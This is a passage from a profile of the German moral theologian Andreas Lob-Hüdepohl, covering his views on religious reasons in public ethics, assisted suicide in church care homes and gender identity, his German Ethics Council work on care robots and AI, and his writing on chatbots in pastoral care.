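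In 2015 he published "Between Prophecy and Silence", on what religious arguments can claim in politics, in the Jesuit monthly *Stimmen der Zeit*. The title is a good guide to his position. The 2009 paper rules out both announcing God's judgement without taking questions and staying silent, which leaves nothing to question. "Interruptions", a 2022 essay on religious narratives in ethical policy advice, treats them as a heuristic, a means of finding things. This fits the modest status he had given them earlier, since a story can help a committee notice something without proving anything.

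### Too little religion, or too much?

Lob-Hüdepohl raises an objection that believers may have, that nothing is left of faith once a theologian has put it in terms an atheist can accept. If "image of God" comes to mean "dignity", philosophers already have the concept and the theologian adds nothing. He says the answer is "not quite simple". He concedes that theological ethics has no criteria of its own for justifying moral judgements, but replies that many of the philosophers' criteria began as Jewish and Christian intuitions, as Habermas has also said.

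A historical debt to religion does not show that anyone needs religion now. His better reply is that he never wanted the secular translation to replace the religious original. Trust that God is present at a deathbed, for instance, has no secular equivalent, and he retains it as something a mourner may hope for. So faith keeps its content, but the part that cannot be translated cannot support a norm for everyone. Catholics who think that revelation contains commands of its own, as Auer's opponents did, will find this inadequate.

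Secular critics make the opposite objection, that religious reasons have no place in public advice. The philosopher John Rawls let citizens use religious reasons in politics provided that they also gave, in due course, reasons that do not depend on a religion. Habermas later argued that citizens may argue from the Bible in newspapers and at meetings, but that only generally accessible reasons count in state institutions such as parliaments, courts and ministries. An advisory council falls roughly between these two settings.

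Lob-Hüdepohl answers that leaving religion out does not automatically make a debate more reasonable, because secular people also bring assumptions about health, happiness and normal life that need examining. He is right, and a council that never heard a religious view of disability or dying would probably miss things. But an atheist can understand "image of God" and still have no reason to accept it, and she would have to obey a law based on it. So religious arguments can help a council decide what to consider, but its recommendations need support that doesn't depend on them. His demand that binding norms rest on reasons open to all seems to commit him to the same conclusion.

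### Assisted suicide in a Catholic care home

In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 2015 law against organised assistance with suicide. It held that the right to decide about one's own death includes the freedom to take one's life and to accept offered help, whether or not one is terminally ill. The court also said that nobody can be obliged to help, and that parliament may regulate assisted suicide to ensure that people decide freely.

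This left church care homes with the difficult question of whether to allow assisted suicide. In a newspaper article in January 2021, the Protestant theologians Reiner Anselm and Isolde Karle and the head of the Protestant welfare organisation Diakonie, Ulrich Lilie, argued that church institutions should make it possible for residents who want it, out of respect for their self-determination. In a joint piece in the same debate, Lob-Hüdepohl and Wolfgang Thierse, a Catholic Social Democrat and former president of the Bundestag, said that the churches must expressly refuse to treat suicide as normal.

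In March 2021 he followed this with an article in a ZdK periodical. Its title, which begins "Self-determination for all!", says that "(church) institutions" must keep open "protected spaces" from organised suicide assistance. He argues from self-determination, the value his opponents appeal to, rather than from the sanctity of life or the church's right to run its own homes. The brackets around "church" extend the argument to secular homes.

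The argument must be roughly that many people in care homes already worry about being a burden, a worry he described in 2002 when he spoke of patients who see themselves as a useless expense. If an assisted suicide organisation visits regularly, a frail woman who had never thought of assisted suicide may feel that staying alive is now a choice she has to justify to her children and the staff. A home that keeps the organisation out protects her freedom not to face the question. This argument depends on the factual premise that such visits put pressure on other residents, which anyone can test, and requires no religious premise.

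A resident who has made up her mind has a competing claim. Suppose she is 88 and lives in the only care home in her town, which happens to be Catholic. Her room is her home, and probably her last one. If she has to move out to exercise her constitutional right, she may be too ill to exercise it at all. She wants the home to let in one visitor, and nobody is asking the nurses to help.

Lob-Hüdepohl has a strong case against homes that offer assisted suicide as a service or let organisations advertise in the hallway. His case against her single visitor is much weaker, because one visitor puts less pressure on others and turning the visitor away would do her great harm. A home could reasonably be stricter if people have a real choice of homes and know the rule before they move in.

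The Council published its own Opinion on suicide in September 2022, when he was a member. The Council adopts its Opinions as a body, so this one is not evidence of his personal view on care homes. The Opinion set out the conditions for a free and responsible decision to die, including enough knowledge, the capacity to judge, and freedom from undue pressure. It also treated prevention as a task for the whole of society, which should not leave people in situations where death seems the lesser evil. Some of this is close to his own writing, such as an article he published for Caritas earlier in 2022 on the dangers of "precarious self-determination". In July 2023 the Bundestag rejected both assisted suicide bills before it.

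### Arguing with his own church

Between 2017 and 2021 he published about sixteen articles and interviews on right-wing populism. Many address fellow Christians, with whom he can argue directly from the creed. In a 2018 article he explains why populist ideas conflict with central Christian beliefs, and in another from that year he opposes populism in the church's "own ranks". He objects above all to what he calls "exclusive solidarities", helping only people of one's own group, and he answers the populists' use of fear with Christian hope. He also spoke and wrote about *Dem Populismus widerstehen* ("Resisting Populism"), the bishops' 2019 guide for parishes, though the bishops, not he, are responsible for its contents.

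Lob-Hüdepohl has pressed the church to change its position on gender identity. The church officially teaches that God created human beings as male and female and that people should accept the sex they were born with. In 2019 he proposed a "bipolar instead of strictly binary" view, with male and female as two poles and room for people between them. In 2022 he said on the church news site katholisch.de that a new sexual ethics must pay attention to gender identities. In a 2023 chapter he looked for evidence in sexual medicine. That June he wrote, under the heading of a right to integrity, about the bill for Germany's Self-Determination Act, which lets people change their registered gender by declaration. IxTheo lists a newer article on recognising the diversity of sexual identities.

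His 2002 rule that norms must make sense to reason also applies to the church. Bishops who teach about sex and gender must therefore justify their teaching in light of what doctors and psychologists find, although medical findings alone cannot show how people ought to live. A defender of the teaching can reply that "male and female" describes God's purpose, not a statistic, but that makes sense only to people who already accept the creed, so by Lob-Hüdepohl's standard it cannot justify a norm for anyone else.

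## What did he do on the German Ethics Council, and what does he say about care robots and AI?

The Ethics Council Act of 2007 provides for 26 members. Parliament proposes half of them and the federal government the other half. The president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years and may reappoint them once. They may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government while they serve.

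Lob-Hüdepohl came in on parliament's half. After the Bundestag chose him in March 2016, its president, Norbert Lammert, formally appointed him on 11 April. His second term began on 30 April 2020 and ran out in spring 2024, so he served for as long as the law allows. (The government was six months late with its next nominations, and until October the Council had four members.)

The Council chooses many of its own subjects, and parliament or the government can give it others. Working groups draft the texts and the full Council adopts them. Members who disagree may explain why in the published text, and the Council sometimes publishes the vote count. In December 2021, 20 of its 24 members voted to extend compulsory Covid-19 vaccination beyond staff in health and care, and four voted against. Thirteen of the 20 wanted it for all adults, and seven only for people at particular risk. Lob-Hüdepohl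 gave an interview that year titled "Vaccination – a moral duty?", but neither his publication list nor his official profile shows how he voted.

His profile on the German Ethics Council's website lists no working groups. It gives the subjects he took on as disability and human rights, ageing and dying, and ethical advice in health care and welfare. He also offered to take press enquiries about religious traditions in a pluralistic society and the ethics of the welfare state. Neither list includes technology, though he eventually wrote a fair amount about it.

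He often published on topics the Council was discussing, so his views and the Council's are easy to confuse. In February 2019, three months after a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, he called for a moratorium in the Catholic monthly *Herder Korrespondenz*. The Council called for an international moratorium that May, but it also held that the human germline is not off limits in principle. The Council's position on the germline is not evidence of what he argued in his article.

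In spring 2020 German medical societies recommended that, if intensive care beds ran out, doctors should choose the patients most likely to survive treatment. In the title of an article on triage that year, Lob-Hüdepohl described as "dangerous" the shift from choosing patients by urgency to choosing them by their prospects of success. The danger is clearest for disabled people, whose impairments may lower their chances of survival, or lead a hurried doctor to think they do. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage.

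### Care robots

The Council held its annual conference, "Care – Robot – Ethics", in Berlin on 26 June 2019. The transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019), shows that Lob-Hüdepohl chaired the second of three forums, on robotics and new images of ageing, and reported on it to the whole conference. Images of ageing can affect design: an engineer who sees old age as a series of breakdowns will tend to build machines that compensate for them, and may never think of one that helps old people do more for themselves. The forum's speakers were Cordula Endter, from a research centre on ageing, the ethicist Arne Manzeschke, and Mark Schweda, who joined the Council three years later.

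The German Ethics Council published *Robotics for Good Care* on 10 March 2020. It is an Opinion of the whole Council, with no dissenting statement, and it cites Lob-Hüdepohl twice, both times to support the idea that people who receive care help to produce it through their responses. He may have contributed more to the text than these two footnotes show.

Germany had about 3.4 million people in need of care in 2017 and too few nurses, so politicians had funded robots and hoped they would help. The Council was less enthusiastic. It avoids the term "nursing robot", because that suggests a machine on a level with a nurse, and it judges each device by whether it contributes to good care. The Council considers care good when it preserves or restores what people need for everyday life and for deciding how to live, and does so within a relationship between people. Studies can show that getting out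 of bed helps patients in general, but carers can tell whether a particular lift hurts only by watching the patient's face. The Council calls the studies "external" evidence and the patient's response "internal" evidence, and it wants carers to use both.

It then assigns responsibility to the people in the room (micro level), institutions and manufacturers (meso level), and the state and the insurance system (macro level).

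For example, an 84-year-old man in a nursing home might no longer be able to stand. Two carers used to lift him from his bed to his wheelchair every morning, but the home has now bought a lifting robot that one carer can operate. At the micro-level, the carer has to explain the robot to him, including the alternatives and what happens if he refuses. They decide together, but he has the last word. He may be glad that nobody needs to hold him in his nightshirt, but he may also miss the carer's arms, because touch calms many people. If staff hoist him without asking, he may feel treated like an object.

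When a patient has advanced dementia and cannot consent, relatives, nurses and doctors have to work out what he would have wanted. The Council also wants carers to keep checking that he is at ease with the care robot. This is close to Lob-Hüdepohl's idea of dense autonomy, which holds that a flinch can count as an expression of the patient's will.

At the meso-level, the manufacturer should have involved residents and nurses from the start, and should not run uncontrolled tests on either group. The home has to train its staff, maintain the robot and keep reviewing whether this man still needs it. Saving money on staff is not a sufficient reason to use it. At the macro-level, long-term care insurance would have to cover lifting robots once research showed that good care requires them, since otherwise only people in richer homes would benefit. The Council also proposes strict liability, so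 that if the robot drops the man, he gets compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless.

Whether the robot is good for him will depend largely on what happens to the second carer. The Council hopes that staff who no longer strain their backs will pay more attention to the person they are moving, but it recognises that managers may instead send them to another room with more to do. It insists that money for robots must not come out of wages or staffing, but its Opinion is not binding, and a home that is short of nurses will be tempted to ignore it.

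The Council is less clear about whether lifting and caring can be separated at all. In one passage it welcomes the separation because it frees the carer to concentrate on the relationship. In another it says that routine help with washing or eating can be distinguished from empathic attention only in theory. If that is right, a machine that does the washing always also removes some of that attention. This probably varies by task and by person, which would fit the Council's recommendation that care guidelines specify which tasks technology may take over and which should stay free of robots.

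The public seems to see both sides too. In a survey that the German Ethics Council cites, three quarters of respondents approved of a technically mature robot that reminds people to eat or take their medicine, 65 per cent approved of one that helps them up after a fall, and half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. Yet Peter Dabrock, then the Council's chair, told the 2019 conference about another survey in which 80.8 per cent expected care robots to leave people with less human attention. These answers are compatible, because a person can want the robot and still distrust those who decide staffing.

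Companion robots raise the harder question of deception. Paro, a robot seal, responds to stroking with sounds and movement, and studies have found that it reduces stress in people with dementia. Critics object that such toys treat old people as infants and fake a bond. The Council thinks the benefits of treating a robot as a partner probably outweigh the harms, but it notes that someone who grows very attached may become depressed when the robot breaks or staff replace it. It also rules out using robots to deceive. These positions are hard to combine when a woman believes the seal is alive, because correcting her every morning would be cruel and playing along would be at least mildly deceptive. The Council leaves such cases to the carers' judgement.

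The Council underestimated how soon talking robots would come into use. In 2020 it thought sophisticated social robots were unlikely to be used in the foreseeable future, partly because speech recognition had trouble with the slurred or halting speech of many people in care. Language models have since made it much easier to build machines that can hold a conversation. From 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging gave hundreds of older people ElliQ, a tabletop device that chats with them and reminds them of things. Machines that can safely wash or dress a frail person have developed much more slowly.

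### The 2023 Opinion on AI

On 20 March 2023 the Council published its Opinion on artificial intelligence, which the president of the Bundestag had requested in 2020. In the press release (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), Alena Buyx, who had succeeded Dabrock as chair, said the basic rules were that AI must extend human flourishing, not diminish it, and must not replace human beings. Presenting the Opinion to journalists, Buyx (2023) pointed out that machine learning had been in use long before ChatGPT, for example to diagnose cancer or to help schoolchildren practise English vocabulary.

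The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) begins with concepts such as intelligence, reason and responsibility. The Council concludes that machines do not act for reasons in the way people do and so cannot be responsible for anything. It then applies its rules to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and ends with problems common to all four.

Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl, a moral theologian who served on the Council with Lob-Hüdepohl, later turned the rules into a method for judging AI in the church. In *Ein Raum unendlicher Weite und Tiefe*, Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl describe a "matrix" for judging how a system affects people's capacity to act. They consider it good at first sight if the system extends that capacity and a problem if it diminishes it. They add that AI can even replace people in some areas, and give the example of software that suggests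 a diagnosis.

That need not contradict Buyx, whose ban presumably concerns the doctor. Software can take over a step in a doctor's work while the doctor still answers for the diagnosis. A more serious difficulty is that one system can extend one person's options and shrink another's. For example, an official with good software can clear twice as many benefit claims in a day, but a claimant she turns down may find nobody in the office who can tell him why. The matrix is useful here only if the people applying it ask whose capacity to act they are measuring.

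### What he has written about machines himself

Apart from his work at the conference, Lob-Hüdepohl's publications on this subject start in 2020. Several titles are questions or describe the work only as "ethische Sortierungen" (a sorting of the ethical issues), so they show more about which questions he thought needed deciding than about his answers.

In the 2020 essay he compares the "Autonomisierung" of machines with the "Autonomie" of human beings. (Manzeschke, from his 2019 forum, co-edited the volume.) Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can use what it senses to do its intended tasks without human intervention, whereas a Kantian calls a person autonomous because she can choose her own ends and answer for them. The Council made the same distinction in its robotics Opinion that year. A learning robot may reach its target in a way its developers didn't expect, but people set the target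 and must take responsibility for what the robot does.

AI agents now work for hours on a single task and set many intermediate goals along the way, which makes it harder to distinguish choosing means from choosing ends. The Council touched on this in 2020, when it warned that robots able to set their own purposes might choose ones that their developers would find immoral or that would be dangerous in nursing care, but it did not take the point further. No statement by Lob-Hüdepohl has come to light on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. His publication list up to 2023 has no title on either subject.

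A 2021 essay returns to disability. Its title asks whether "Sensorprothetik" (sensor prosthetics) is an engine of inclusion or an accelerator of exclusion. A cochlear implant, for instance, picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve, so a deaf girl who has one may be able to follow lessons at her local school. But if the school then cancels its sign-language interpreter on the grounds that deaf children can now get implants, a deaf boy who has no implant, or doesn't want one, is worse off than before the technology existed.

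Lob-Hüdepohl's view of inclusion fairly clearly implies that the girl may have her implant and that the school still owes the boy his interpreter. It offers less guidance to parents deciding for a baby, when waiting until the child can choose would make the implant much less useful. Automatic captions have improved a great deal since 2021, and they help by changing the classroom rather than the child's body.

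In 2023 he wrote about AI in services for children and young people. According to the subtitle, the paper presents the Ethics Council's ethical principles, so here he was passing on the Council's position. In this field, missing a case of neglect and wrongly suspecting a family are both terrible mistakes. Since 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20. The score may alert a tired worker to a pattern in old records, but it may also lead her to stop trusting her own impression of the family. Poor families also leave more traces in public records than rich ones. By the Council's test, the software is acceptable if the worker can disagree with it and give the parents her own reasons. Even if a policy requires this, it is difficult to keep up when many calls are waiting.

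That year he also gave a magazine for local councillors an interview on AI in public administration, headed "(High) time for bots?" Since then many social workers, in England for example, have begun using AI to write up their visits. This is a more modest use than scoring risk, but it still affects what the next person to read the file believes about a family.

### Can a machine give pastoral care?

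In 2023 Lob-Hüdepohl listed an article, then still in press, on whether artificial intelligence can provide pastoral care (*Seelsorge*, "care of souls"). Pastoral care includes a chaplain's visit to a dying patient, a talk after a funeral, and confession. The article's subtitle counts it among the "personennahe Dienstleistungen", services that involve close contact with a person. The Council had described nursing in much the same way.

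The same journal published what appears to be the same article under a new title a year later. In *Seelsorge durch 'Spriritual-Carebots'?*, Lob-Hüdepohl (2024) starts from blessing robots and chatbots with religious content. He asks whether they expand or reduce people's capacity to act for themselves, and whether they can replace human beings or at most simulate them at particular stages of an activity. He writes that the answers depend on the "core logic" of the activity and on how one understands the relation between people and AI. In the abstract, he describes the article as preliminary clarification and does not come down for or against the machines.

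"Core logic" is the useful idea here. If a man wants to know what his church teaches about cremation, a chatbot can tell him, probably faster than the parish office. If he is in a hospital at three in the morning while his wife dies, he doesn't lack information. A chaplain, who will also die one day, can stay with him, promise to come back tomorrow, and keep that promise. A chatbot can produce the same sentences, but on the Council's view that only persons can take responsibility, nobody has promised him anything. Still, there may be no chaplain in the building at that hour, and a man who would never call a priest may type a question into his phone. Without the chatbot, he would often have no realistic source of help.

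In a 2023 interview with katholisch.de, Lob-Hüdepohl also discussed AI in confession, the Eucharist and sermons. Under Catholic law, only a priest can absolve sins or consecrate the bread and wine, so AI cannot take over those roles, but its use in sermons is an open question. Earlier that year, several hundred people at a Protestant church congress in Bavaria attended a service largely written by ChatGPT and delivered by avatars on a screen. A priest who gets help with a draft is doing what priests have long done with books of model sermons, but a congregation might reasonably expect him to believe what he reads out.

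Use has grown quickly since he wrote. Aeschlimann (2025), in *Religiöse Chatbots boomen*, reports that millions of people look for spiritual guidance, prayers and comfort online, and describes an "AI Jesus" that takes questions around the clock on a streaming platform. According to Jesus.ch's *«Seelsorge» durch Künstliche Intelligenz?*, a Barna survey of about 1,500 US adults in November 2025 found that a third of Christians rated spiritual advice from AI as highly as a pastor's. Practising Christians were more inclined to trust it than others were. The question was about advice, though, which is the part of a pastor's work a chatbot can most easily imitate, so the man in the corridor might answer differently.
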